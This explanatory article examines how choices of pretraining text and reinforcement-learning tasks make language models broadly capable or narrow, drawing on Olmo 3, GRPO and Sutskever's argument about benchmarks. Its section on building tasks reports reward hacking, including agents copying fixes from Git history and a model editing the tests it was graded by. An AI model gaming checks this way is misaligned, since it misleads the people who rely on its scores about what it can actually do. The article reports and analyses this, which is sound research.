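# Pretraining Data Selection and Reinforcement-Learning Environment Design as Sources of Capability and Narrowness in Language Models

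## How language models are trained, and the argument about narrowness

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. Developers first train a model to predict a huge amount of text, then have it attempt tasks that people have designed, while a program scores each attempt. At both stages, people choose the text or tasks, and their choices affect what the finished model can do. Training sometimes produces narrowness, which means that a model improves a lot on the kind of material it trained on but improves little, or even gets worse, elsewhere. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI and now head of the company Safe Superintelligence, argued that the later stage of training helps explain why models do better on tests than in actual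 use.

### Learning from text

In pretraining, the first stage, developers split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model predicts each token from those before it. Given "Water boils at 100 degrees", for example, the model might assign "Celsius" a probability of 0.2 and spread the rest over "Fahrenheit", a comma and many thousands of other tokens. The training program then computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. If that token is "Celsius", the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61; at a probability of 0.8, it would be 0.22. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss.

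Pretraining needs no human labels because the text itself supplies the correct next token, so every token of every document provides a training signal. The procedure is the same for a court judgment, a recipe or a Python program. Learning any regularity that helps predict the text, from spelling to the structure of a proof, lowers the loss.

Most companies keep the details of their training private, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate model versions from every stage of training its Olmo 3 family of models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Next came mid-training, in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but from a smaller and more selective body of text. The team chose 100 billion tokens for this stage, less than 2 per cent of the pretraining figure, to strengthen code,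 mathematics and question answering. A typical mid-training document might be an algebra problem followed by a full worked solution, which the model predicts token by token, as in pretraining. The team also included instructions with good responses, and "thinking traces", which are passages of step-by-step reasoning, to prepare the model for later training.

After learning to predict text, the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering went through two shorter steps and then reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning it learned to imitate example responses, and in preference tuning it learned to favour the better of two responses. The team also made an experimental version by starting reinforcement learning directly from the base model, which had only learned to predict text.

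### Learning from graded attempts

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts at a problem, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for the research group Epoch AI, define an environment as the actions the model can take and the setting that determines their effects. They define a task as a prompt that sets an objective in that environment, together with a grader, which is the program or model that scores the attempt.

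One of their examples is fixing a bug. The task specifies a particular version of a software project in which some tests fail. The environment supplies an operating system and tools for reading and editing the files. The model explores the project, changes some code, perhaps runs it, and stops. The grader then runs the tests and gives the attempt a 1 if they pass and a 0 otherwise.

That single number has to become an adjustment to billions of parameters. A widely used way of doing this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which a team at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same problem several times, and the training program compares the attempts with one another. Each attempt receives an advantage:

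$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes every token of that attempt more likely in similar circumstances, and a negative one makes them all less likely.

Suppose that 2 of 8 attempts at the bug succeed. The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each success therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The two successes together weigh as much as the six failures, so the advantages sum to zero. The same arithmetic for other groups of eight gives this:

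| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

The top and bottom rows matter most for the argument about narrowness. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so training favors no attempt over another. The model then learns nothing from the group, however much computing the attempts used.

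In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) proved that for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one problem points from the failed attempts towards the successful ones, and its size scales with the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The proof leaves out two standard terms that keep the model from changing too fast. An evenly split group therefore produces the largest update, and a unanimous group, in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, produces none. The chance of a unanimous group is $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the problem and $G$ is the number of attempts. If the model solves a problem one time in twenty, eight attempts are unanimous about 66 per cent of the time. With 64 attempts, the number the DeepSeek team used, the chance is below 4 per cent. Bay and Yearick calculated that on a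 collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, 44 per cent of groups of eight would produce no update.

An RL task has to suit the model being trained. A problem that is far too hard for the model is as useless as one it always solves, and a useful problem may no longer be useful a month later. Pretraining has no such requirement, because the model can learn from any sentence it predicts imperfectly.

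A second difference is that, in the basic form of GRPO, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step or to a pointless detour before it. An attempt may run to thousands of steps, and the model learns nothing from them until the grader has scored the result. The DeepSeek team also tried scoring each reasoning step separately. This did better in its mathematics experiments, but it requires a second model that can distinguish good steps from bad ones.

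### Sutskever's argument

Sutskever made the argument in conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Patel had remarked that the models seemed smarter than their economic impact would imply. Sutskever agreed, and called it one of the most confusing things about them. His explanation comes out in pieces over several minutes of talk. In order, it runs roughly as follows:

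1. Pretraining took in all the data, so nobody had to choose. In his words, "When you do pre-training, you need all the data."
2. RL requires a choice. Somebody must decide which environments to build, and the range of possible ones is huge.
3. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare models, inspire the choice. A company wants good figures on release day, so its researchers ask what training would help with those tests. Sutskever thinks that this happens "inadvertently".
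4. Models generalise poorly from what they practise.
5. So scores run ahead of usefulness.

The conclusion needs both premise 3 and premise 4. Aiming at benchmarks would do little harm if practice on benchmark-like problems made a model better at all related tasks. Poor generalisation would matter less if developers drew their tasks from the work users bring, because the practice would already cover most of what users need. Patel drew two remedies from this. To address premise 3, developers could widen the set of environments so that the model practises building good applications as well as winning contests. To address premise 4, researchers could look for a way of training in which learning from one environment improves performance in others.

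Premise 1 is false if taken literally, since developers filter and reweight their pretraining text, sometimes heavily. But the argument depends little on it, because premises 2 to 5 would hold even if developers had always selected pretraining data carefully. Premise 1 adds a contrast between pretraining and RL, which offers a reason why the gap between scores and usefulness might have grown when RL did. That contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Barber and Denain report that some developers use successful attempts from RL environments as text for mid-training, so models can learn from designed tasks before RL starts.

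Sutskever based premise 2 on hearsay, saying that "from what I hear" all the companies have teams that produce new environments. The interviews by Barber and Denain support this and also describe outside suppliers. His later remark that companies now use more computing for RL than for pretraining, which he credited to people on Twitter, is less well supported. It may be true of the largest developers, but it was not true of everyone, at least when measured by training time. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, everything after the base model's text training took about 9 of the 56 days.

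Another insider supports Premise 3. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (December 2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote of a general loss of trust in benchmarks. His reason is that a benchmark is, almost by construction, a set of tasks with answers that a program can check, which is just what RL needs. The bug-fixing environment described above, for example, closely resembles SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark. Sutskever says that developers drift towards the tests inadvertently, while Karpathy says that they "inevitably" build environments close to the benchmarks. Neither says how many environments began this way. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require, and Patel commented that the real reward hacking might be going on among the human researchers.

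Sutskever supported premise 4 by comparing models with people. A fifteen-year-old has met a tiny fraction of the text that a model trains on and knows far less, yet knows it more deeply and would not make the model's mistakes. Evolution might explain some of this, and Sutskever allows that sight and movement probably come with a great deal built in after hundreds of millions of years of selection. But mathematics and programming are too recent for that, and people still learn them quickly and reliably, so he infers that people have a better way of learning. The inference is reasonable, but it supports only part of premise 4. It is weak evidence of how far a model's practice on contest problems carries over to other programming, which only experiments on models can settle.

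Sutskever offered this as one of two possible explanations. The other, which he called the more whimsical, is that RL itself makes models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused". That explanation does not depend on which environments developers choose.

Sutskever's example was a familiar annoyance of coding with an AI assistant in 2025. A user points out a bug, and the model apologises, fixes it and introduces a second bug. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologises again and brings back the first, and the two can alternate indefinitely. Sutskever said of the example only that "something strange is going on". Either explanation fits, since a model that attends only to the latest complaint would behave like this, and so would a model whose training had included few long exchanges with a dissatisfied user. The second is plausible because, according to Barber and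 Denain, benchmarks typically test a single turn.

Some listeners thought Sutskever was predicting that progress would stop. He clarified on 28 November that scaling up current methods would continue to bring improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

### The two programmers

Sutskever illustrated premise 4 with an analogy. One student decides to become the best competitive programmer and practises for 10,000 hours, solving every available problem and memorising every technique. Another finds the contests fun, practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Patel said the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever said models are a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every past contest problem,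 generate variations and train models on all of them.

The analogy is persuasive, but it supports less than it seems to. The two students differ in talent as well as in hours of practice. Someone who excels after 100 hours was probably gifted to begin with, and that gift would explain the better career. The story doesn't imply that the first student's extra 9,900 hours did any harm. It does imply that a high score after a little practice is stronger evidence of general ability than the same score after a great deal of practice on the same kind of problem, which is important when interpreting benchmark results.

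Patel then asked what a model has that corresponds to whatever the second student had before the 100 hours began. Sutskever answered that such people have "it", and that he had known one as an undergraduate. The obvious candidate for a model's "it" is pretraining, but Patel objected that pretraining might not be so different from the 10,000 hours. The contest problems, the textbooks and the discussions of them are already in the text, so the model gets the same practice during pretraining. On this view, pretraining may generalise no better than RL does, and its gaps are harder to find only because it covers so much ground.

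Sutskever replied that pretraining has two strengths, which are that there is a lot of data and that nobody has to think hard about what to include. He said the data are natural and cover much of what people do and think, "the whole world as projected by people onto text". He added that it is very hard to work out how a model relies on its pretraining data, and that he saw no human counterpart to pretraining. His reply is compatible with the objection, because text that covers nearly everything would make a model look general whether or not it could go beyond its training data. Later in the interview he said that with more pretraining a model gets better at everything, "more or less uniformly", which is also what one would expect from wide coverage alone.

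If Patel is right, both stages of training are practice, the first on a vast range of material and the second on a few narrow areas, and premise 4 applies to both. A narrow second stage would then no longer be spoiling a broad first one. Sutskever might well accept this, since his complaint about generalisation concerns the models as a whole. Patel went further in June 2026. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he wrote that it was not clear that models had become much better at learning from few examples in recent years, and that developers seemed instead to have widened and improved the data.

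### Three senses of narrowness

Sutskever and Patel use "narrow" and its relatives for several different faults, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The oldest complaint about narrowness is that a system has few skills. Sutskever traces the phrase "narrow AI" to chess programs that could beat Garry Kasparov but do nothing else. Current language models are not narrow in this sense, since the same model can translate a letter, write a database query and explain a tax rule. Reinforcement learning (RL) could still make a model's abilities more uneven by greatly improving some skills and leaving others unchanged. Testing the model on many subjects before and after RL would show whether this happens.

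A model may also have a skill that it can use only in one setting. Contest problems are short and self-contained, with exact specifications and tests that determine whether a solution is correct. Working programmers spend much of their day in a large body of old code, handling vague requests that have several acceptable answers. Patel asked why a model that is superhuman at contests should not also be a more tasteful programmer in this everyday work. Detecting this fault requires testing the same skill in different settings. A test of many subjects would miss it if every subject came in the same tidy format. Sutskever's five steps mainly concern this fault.

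Single-mindedness is a problem with how a model behaves. The model in the two-bug example can evidently fix either bug, and it has had plenty of training in that domain. It fails because it follows the latest instruction and neglects the rest of the job. This could happen even in the environment where the model trained, if the grader checked only the immediate objective. Adding more environments might not fix the problem, and might make it worse if each one rewarded the same behavior.

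## How pretraining text is selected

The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion web documents and trained on about 3.15 billion of them, roughly one in eighty. Sutskever's premise 1, that pretraining took in everything and so developers didn't have to choose data, therefore needs some revision. How much it needs depends on the kind of choice developers make. Removing spam and duplicates does little to steer a model, but tripling the amount of code because coding scores improve is much closer to what Sutskever said happens in RL.

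Few developers publish enough to show how they select pretraining text. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) checked 41 language models against a list of disclosure criteria. Of the 27 open-weight models, whose finished parameters anyone can download, 23 had adequate documentation of the pretraining corpus's size, but none had adequate documentation of the kinds of text it contained. Most of the figures below therefore come from Olmo 3 and small research models, and the largest commercial models may differ.

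### From web pages to documents

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ettinger and colleagues reduced it as follows:

| Step | Criterion | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Pull the main text out of each page | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filters | Drop spam, adult sites, non-English pages, and pages of odd length or with too many symbols or repetitions | 38.8 billion |
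| Exact deduplication | Keep one copy of identical documents | 12.8 billion |
| Fuzzy deduplication | Keep the latest of several near-identical documents | 9.8 billion |
| Substring deduplication | Cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more | 9.7 billion |
| Sampling | Favour certain topics and high-scoring text | 3.15 billion |

A web page arrives as code, with menus and hidden elements around the text, and a program called an extractor separates the text from the rest. Developers have usually picked one extractor, sometimes for its speed, because the choice made little difference to scores on standard tests. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three popular extractors over the same pages and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, only 39 per cent passed with more than one.

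They also gathered pages that contained data tables, made these a fifth of the training text for 7-billion-parameter models, and tested the models on questions about tables. The model trained on text from Resiliparse, the extractor that the Olmo 3 team used, scored 11.9 per cent. Models trained on text from the other two extractors scored 3.7 and 1.6 per cent. The extractor with the lowest score generally deletes tables, and its result was hardly better than the 1.1 per cent scored by a model that trained for twice as long without the table pages. People who build corpora seldom test for this skill, so they could choose an extractor for its speed and not notice that the choice largely determined whether their model learned to read tables.

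Deduplication keeps the model from training repeatedly on the same boilerplate, but it also discards some information about quality, since documents with many copies tend to be slightly better than average. The Olmo 3 team accepted that loss so that it could start from a deduplicated pool and later repeat documents according to its own measure of quality.

### What counts as quality

Because 9.7 billion documents are too many for people to read, a small classifier scores each one. The Olmo 3 team trained its classifier to distinguish a sample of ordinary web text from a mix of chatbot conversations, instructions with responses, and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. A high score therefore means roughly that a document reads more like a helpful explanation than the average web page does. Within each of 24 topics, the team sorted documents into 20 bands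 by score.

The method descends from DCLM-Baseline, a web corpus from 2024. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), its makers kept the 10 per cent of documents that a similar classifier scored highest. *OLMoE* (2024) compared a mix based on DCLM-Baseline with the Allen Institute's older corpus, holding the rest of the training fixed. The new mix did clearly better, especially on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects. The paper attributes this to DCLM's makers having judged versions of their corpus by MMLU and other benchmarks. FineWeb-Edu, another 2024 corpus, instead relied on a language model's ratings of how educational each page was.

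So benchmarks had helped to define "quality" well before the recent growth of RL. Still, such a filter may narrow a corpus less than its good examples suggest. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that quality classifiers help mainly by removing bad text, and that the text they keep does not much resemble the good examples. The classifiers also pick up accidental features. One gave shorter texts higher scores until the researchers matched the lengths of the bad examples to those of the good ones.

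### Mixture weights

After cleaning the data, the team had about 9.3 trillion tokens and wanted a training mix of about 6 trillion. Code would have made up 1.5 per cent of the mix if every source had contributed in proportion to its size, but the team raised its share to 6.9 per cent.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Share of the mix | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 billion | 4,510 billion | 76.1% | 0.6 |
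| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Papers in LaTeX format | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.04% | 0.7 |

The last column shows the number of tokens in the mix divided by the number available. The mix includes each mathematical page more than four times on average, but leaves out about two-thirds of the web pages. The ratio for web pages is as high as 0.6 because some of the remaining pages appear several times.

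Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, explain how the team finds such weights. They train a "swarm" of tiny models, with 30 million parameters each, on different mixes. They then measure each one's loss on the correct answers to 52 benchmark tasks in mathematics, code and common-sense question answering, adjusted for the length of the answer. For each task $i$ they fit a curve that predicts this loss from the mix:

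$$\hat f_i(p) = c_i + \exp(A_i \cdot p)$$

Here $p$ is the list of shares, one per source, $c_i$ is a floor on the loss, and $A_i$ holds a number for each source, which is lower the more that source helps with the task. A solver then looks for the shares with the lowest average predicted loss, with a penalty for moving far from the natural proportions. This works because the ranking of mixes among tiny models largely carries over to bigger ones. At one billion parameters, a mix found this way did 11.6 per cent better on the tasks than the natural proportions.

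Because the benchmarks are the selection criterion, changing them changes the corpus. When Ettinger and colleagues used tests that emphasised mathematics, coding or question answering, the method produced a mix that favoured that ability. With the full set of tests, it sharply raised the share of web pages about science and software. One-billion-parameter models trained on the reweighted web text improved on average but got slightly worse on 13 of 54 tasks. To check for overfitting, the team held out four benchmarks until the model was finished.

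Data selection could weaken abilities that few benchmarks test, and social reasoning may be one of them. In August 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) reported in *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* that researchers had traced Olmo's social reasoning back to its training text and found that writing rich in dialogue and personal relationships had an outsized influence. Only one of the 43 tasks in the Olmo 3 benchmarks tests social reasoning. Nobody seems to have measured whether the shift towards science and software weakened this ability.

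*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) tested how much mixture weights matter by training small models on the mix predicted to be best for a given benchmark and on the mix predicted to be worst. The researchers based these predictions on estimates, drawn from existing models, of how much each kind of text helps with each benchmark. The models ranked as predicted on all three benchmarks and at both sizes, 30 million and 150 million parameters. The gap was widest on a coding benchmark, where the best mix consisted largely of mathematics and code and the worst largely of books and encyclopedias. On that benchmark, the difference in loss between the two smaller models was 31 per cent of the loss of a model trained on a balanced mix.

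Mixing sources does not always help, though. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) argues that adding a second source makes a model improve faster with more data only if the sources differ enough, for example in how often rare tokens appear. In its experiment with an 81.5-million-parameter model, a mix of two sources with similar token frequencies gave no advantage over either one alone.

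### Repeating favoured sources

Good text is limited, so increasing its share of the training data often means repeating it. In a training run fixed at 10 trillion tokens, one pass through a source of 50 billion tokens makes up 0.5 per cent of the run. Four passes make up 2 per cent, and reaching 10 per cent would take twenty.

Four passes is a common limit because earlier research found that training on the same text up to about four times is nearly as good as training on new text, after which the benefit fades. Chen and colleagues build such a limit into their solver. If a source has $N_j$ tokens, the run has $R$ tokens and the limit is $k$ passes, the source's share of the mix cannot exceed $kN_j/R$, which is 2 per cent in the example. Loosening the limit changed their mix considerably, raising the share of software pages and lowering that of literature. This implies that much of the literature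 was included only because the software pages had run out.

Repetition also spoils the small experiments developers use to choose a mix. Suppose the developer in the example tries out mixes on a run one-sixteenth as long, of 625 billion tokens. A 2 per cent share is now 12.5 billion tokens, a quarter of the source, so nothing is repeated. The trial therefore doesn't measure the harm of repetition, and the favoured source looks better than it will in the full run. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy of shrinking the source in proportion to the run. With only 3.125 billion tokens of the source available, 12.5 billion tokens again means four passes.

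Zhou and colleagues combined a small set of good Wikipedia articles with ordinary web text, then compared the mix that a single short trial recommended with the mix that was best at full length. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model, the ordinary trial got the share of web text wrong by 85 percentage points. Shrinking the Wikipedia set for the trial cut the error to 10 points, but at 30 million parameters this did worse than the ordinary trial. The 85-point error probably overstates the problem for a real developer, because they scored the models only on more Wikipedia text, so a short trial would recommend using almost nothing else. Still, the work shows that developers can choose a mix carefully and get it badly wrong.

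The Olmo 3 team applied the same idea to quality within the web text. For each topic, it chose how many times to include documents from each quality band, up to seven. In one example, the team dropped the bottom 40 per cent of a topic and repeated the top 5 per cent seven times. This approach did better than including every document above a cutoff once, at least when good text was scarce.

### Selecting text that resembles a test

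A developer could also pick documents directly for their resemblance to benchmark questions. Researchers at Apple tried this in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). They turned benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when texts are similar. They then ranked the documents by closeness to each of more than 14,000 questions and scored each document based on its best rank. They trained a classifier to predict these scores, ran it over the entire web corpus, and used the top-scoring 10 per cent of the text as the training set.

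Where a benchmark had practice questions, the team used only those. Even the top documents resembled the questions only moderately, and removing passages that overlapped with the tests barely changed the results. So the gains probably did not come from leaked answers.

Selecting text to improve scores on ten standard benchmarks let models match DCLM-Baseline's scores with 40 to 55 per cent of the compute, depending on which of two web collections the text came from. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens scored 66.5 on those ten, against 64.8 with DCLM-Baseline and 63.3 with no selection. On 39 other benchmarks, however, it scored 44.2, which is 2.1 points below DCLM-Baseline, even though the ten cover world knowledge, language and common sense. Selecting text for the 39 instead gave 46.4 on those and 65.0 on the ten, both slightly above DCLM-Baseline's 46.3 and 64.8.

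Selecting text for a single benchmark produced much narrower models. A model trained on text selected for PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, scored 82.6 per cent on PIQA and 27.0 on MMLU, where guessing gets 25. Selecting for MMLU gave 53.0 on MMLU and 74.1 on PIQA. Unselected text gave an average of 56.0 over the ten tests. Selecting for PIQA alone lowered that average to 53.5, and selecting for each of four other single benchmarks also lowered it. These models were trained by ordinary pretraining on web pages, so narrowness does not require RL.

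The Apple study also contains the best evidence for Sutskever's side. The more computing the team used, the less it paid to be selective. Keeping 3 per cent of the text worked best at $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, 10 per cent at around $10^{22}$, and 30 per cent beyond $10^{23}$, according to a fitted curve:

$$F = 4\times10^{-5} \times C^{0.25}$$

where $F$ is the percentage to keep and $C$ the number of operations. Taken at face value, the curve reaches 100 per cent at about $4\times10^{25}$. That is hundreds of times beyond the range of the experiments, where the researchers themselves suspect another curve might fit better. The trend was also much weaker when they kept the model's size fixed and only trained it for longer. Still, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* likewise found that the best cutoff depends on the computing available. For very large models, something near "all the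 data" may be the right policy once developers have removed spam and duplicates.

### Mid-training and text written for models

Developers have more control over the text in mid-training, where the amounts are small enough for them to commission it. The Olmo 3 team kept question-and-answer material out of pretraining, partly because it affects test scores so much that it would have obscured the effects of everything else. Other language models wrote or rewrote more than half of Olmo 3's mid-training text.

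To see what the mix itself contributed, Ettinger and colleagues ran two deliberately lopsided versions of this stage. One dropped mathematics, code and reasoning traces in favour of question answering, instructions and web text. The other dropped question answering and instructions. The scores were as follows:

| Mid-training mix | Science, multiple choice | Other multiple choice | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
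|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 66.3 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning | 62.5 | 69.6 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 35.6 |
| Final mix | 66.4 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 57.3 | 31.2 |

Mathematics scores ranged from 27.5 to 60.8 depending on the text chosen for this short stage. Despite its breadth, the final mix roughly matched the question-answering mix on question answering and came within 5 points of the other mix in mathematics and code. In this experiment, models became narrow mainly because the team left out a kind of text, and a moderate amount of each kind was enough to prevent it.

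Some of the commissioned text stays close to its source, such as a set of mathematical web pages that a language model rewrote more clearly. Other text closely resembles exam preparation. The team took the 7,500 practice problems of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, had a model write 100 similar problems for each, and added worked solutions. When these made up half of the data in a short training run, scores rose by 13.2 points on MATH and 13.9 points on a benchmark of school arithmetic. Sutskever's first student represents this practice of collecting contest problems and generating variations, which here happens before RL begins.

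Another set consisted of multiple-choice questions made from Reddit discussions. Compared with web text alone, it raised the MMLU score from 55.6 to 58.8 and lowered the school arithmetic score from 22.4 to 21.2. The exam format itself seems to matter. The team tried several kinds of rewritten web text from a public collection called Nemotron-CC, and only the question-and-answer pairs were worth including. The other kinds, such as condensed passages and lists of facts, did worse than natural text. The final mid-training mix included 3 billion tokens of questions and answers about Wikipedia passages, while the pretraining mix included only 2.5 billion tokens from its Wikipedia and Wikibooks source.

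Some existing collections contained benchmarks, including entire test sets. After the team removed them, scores fell substantially on some tests, but not all. Scores on school arithmetic even rose, perhaps because the leaked problems had a different format from the test.

Ai2 has kept this sequence of stages. *Introducing Olmicro*, which Ai2 published on 30 November 2026, describes five small models pretrained on between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens, depending on size, and then trained on 100 billion curated tokens. The smallest model's curated text is almost a quarter the size of its pretraining text.

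### Choosing text and creating an objective

There is still a real difference between all this and designing an RL task. Selection amounts to giving each document $d$ a weight $w_d$, which is zero if the developer drops it and four if the model reads it four times. Training then reduces the weighted sum of the losses:

$$\sum_d w_d\,\ell(d)$$

In pretraining, the developer decides how heavily to weight different text, but within each document the right answer is whatever the author wrote next. A recipe was written to get a cake baked and a court judgment to settle a dispute, without a language model in mind. In an RL task, the developer writes the prompt and the grader and so decides what counts as success, which reweighting pretraining text cannot achieve.

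The size of web corpora helps explain why selecting text to raise benchmark scores does limited damage. The Apple researchers kept only a tenth of their 24-trillion-token corpus, but that tenth still contained many things that no benchmark covers. A set of reinforcement-learning tasks has no such surplus because it contains only what its designers thought of.

Synthetic text weakens the distinction. A useful test is whether a document would exist if nobody were training a model. The variations on MATH problems would not, because their only purpose is to make a model better at such problems. A rephrased encyclopedia article is an intermediate case, since a person chose the content and a model generated the wording. According to the Apple study, 1.9 trillion of Nemotron-CC's 6.3 trillion tokens are rephrased text. In Olmo 3, synthetic text accounts for about 58 per cent of mid-training but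 only about 1 per cent of pretraining and mid-training combined.

One of the Olmo 3 data sources closely resembles RL. The team used programs to generate problems whose answers another program can check, had other models write out their reasoning, and kept only the attempts that passed the check. Each problem therefore has a prompt and a grader, the two parts of an RL task. The remaining difference is that Olmo 3 learned to predict other models' successful attempts, while in RL it would have had to make its own.

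## How reinforcement-learning tasks are chosen

Many bug-fixing tasks are made from repairs that programmers have already completed. On GitHub, where programmers store and share code, someone who fixes a bug submits the change as a pull request, which the project's maintainers accept or reject. To turn a fix into a training task, a model developer restores the project to its state just before the fix and uses the tests that came with the fix to grade the model's solution.

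*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026) describes how SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks, selects its tasks automatically. It starts with 450,000 pull requests and keeps those that maintainers accepted, that describe the problem adequately, that affect more than one file and that add or change tests. A language model then works out how to install each project, and a program runs the tests before and after the original fix. At least one test must fail before the fix, every failing test must pass after it, and no test that passed before may break. This leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5 per cent of the original pull requests. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a similar number, 24,667, to train its V3.2 model.

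The projects that remain after selection are public, well tested and easy to install, and they have clear bug reports. A developer could end up training a model mostly on such projects without intending to.

### What each part of a task can teach

The restored project usually comes with a record of every change, kept by a program called Git. If the task's builder forgets to delete the later entries, the model can look up the fix. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that users of SWE-bench Verified caught AI agents doing this. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi released for its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks of this kind. CMLKevin and Sun plan to audit environments for Chinese developers, so they have an interest in the problem, but the fault is easy to check for. During training, an attempt that copies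 the fix earns full marks, so the model could learn to search the record before reading the code.

Deleting the history is not enough if the model's tools include an internet connection, because the model can download the repaired project. Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a model may ignore a tool if it can solve the training problems without it, so developers have to find problems hard enough to require the tool. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many cloned websites are buggy and useless for training, and a model that practised on one might learn quirks that the real site does not have.

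A task's prompt is usually more complete than a real user's request. SWE-rebench drops pull requests with poor descriptions, so a model trained on the rest could learn to start editing at once and never ask what the user meant. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) reports that, on calendar tasks built by the data company Turing, agents succeeded about 90 per cent of the time when the prompt gave each calendar's exact identifier, and about 40 per cent when it described the calendars in ordinary language. This test doesn't show what training on either wording would do.

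SWE-rebench checks only that its tests fail on the broken code and pass on the original fix, so the tests may still accept a bad fix or reject a different good one. When tests are too lenient, a model can learn to pass them without writing good code, and Patel and Kourabi say that heavy use of such tests has this effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, sometimes edited the tests themselves.

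If the tests are too strict, a correct solution can score zero, for example because it uses a different function name from the one the tests require. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese business-press report on companies that sell training data, reports that OpenAI checked 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found substantial faults in 59.4 per cent. Overly strict tests could teach a model to guess or recall what the original programmer did, since the fix may well have been in its pretraining text.

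The developer also sets a limit on the time, steps or tokens for each attempt. When the attempt ends, the grader scores it and the environment resets. A model could learn to stop as soon as the tests are likely to pass, and to skip any checking that does not affect the score. It is not penalized for a clumsy repair that would make the next month's work harder, because training does not include that later work. Longer tasks would help a little, but they slow each round of training and spread a single score over more steps.

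### Who builds tasks, and at what price

Interviewees told Barber and Denain that robustness against reward hacking was the most important sign of quality, and that the first version of a grader is rarely robust. This is partly why building tasks has become a business. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that specialise in it, most with fewer than 20 employees and between one and three customers. Older data companies such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, can staff a large project quickly. Mercor has bought an environment builder, Deeptune (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Model developers also build tasks themselves to avoid paying a supplier's margin and to keep their training priorities secret.

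The interviews date from early 2026, and the Chinese prices below from November of that year.

| Item | Price in US dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mock-up of a website | about 20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Close replica of a complex product such as Slack | about 300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Typical task | 200 to 2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Unusually complex software task | up to 20,000, rarely | Barber and Denain |
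| Record of a user's actions, China | about 150 to 440 (1,000 to 3,000 yuan) | Huxiu |
| Record of a complete work process, China | about 1,500 (10,000 yuan) | Huxiu |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. The Chinese figures are prices for records of work, which a supplier may still have to combine with a prompt and a grader, so they are only roughly comparable with task prices.

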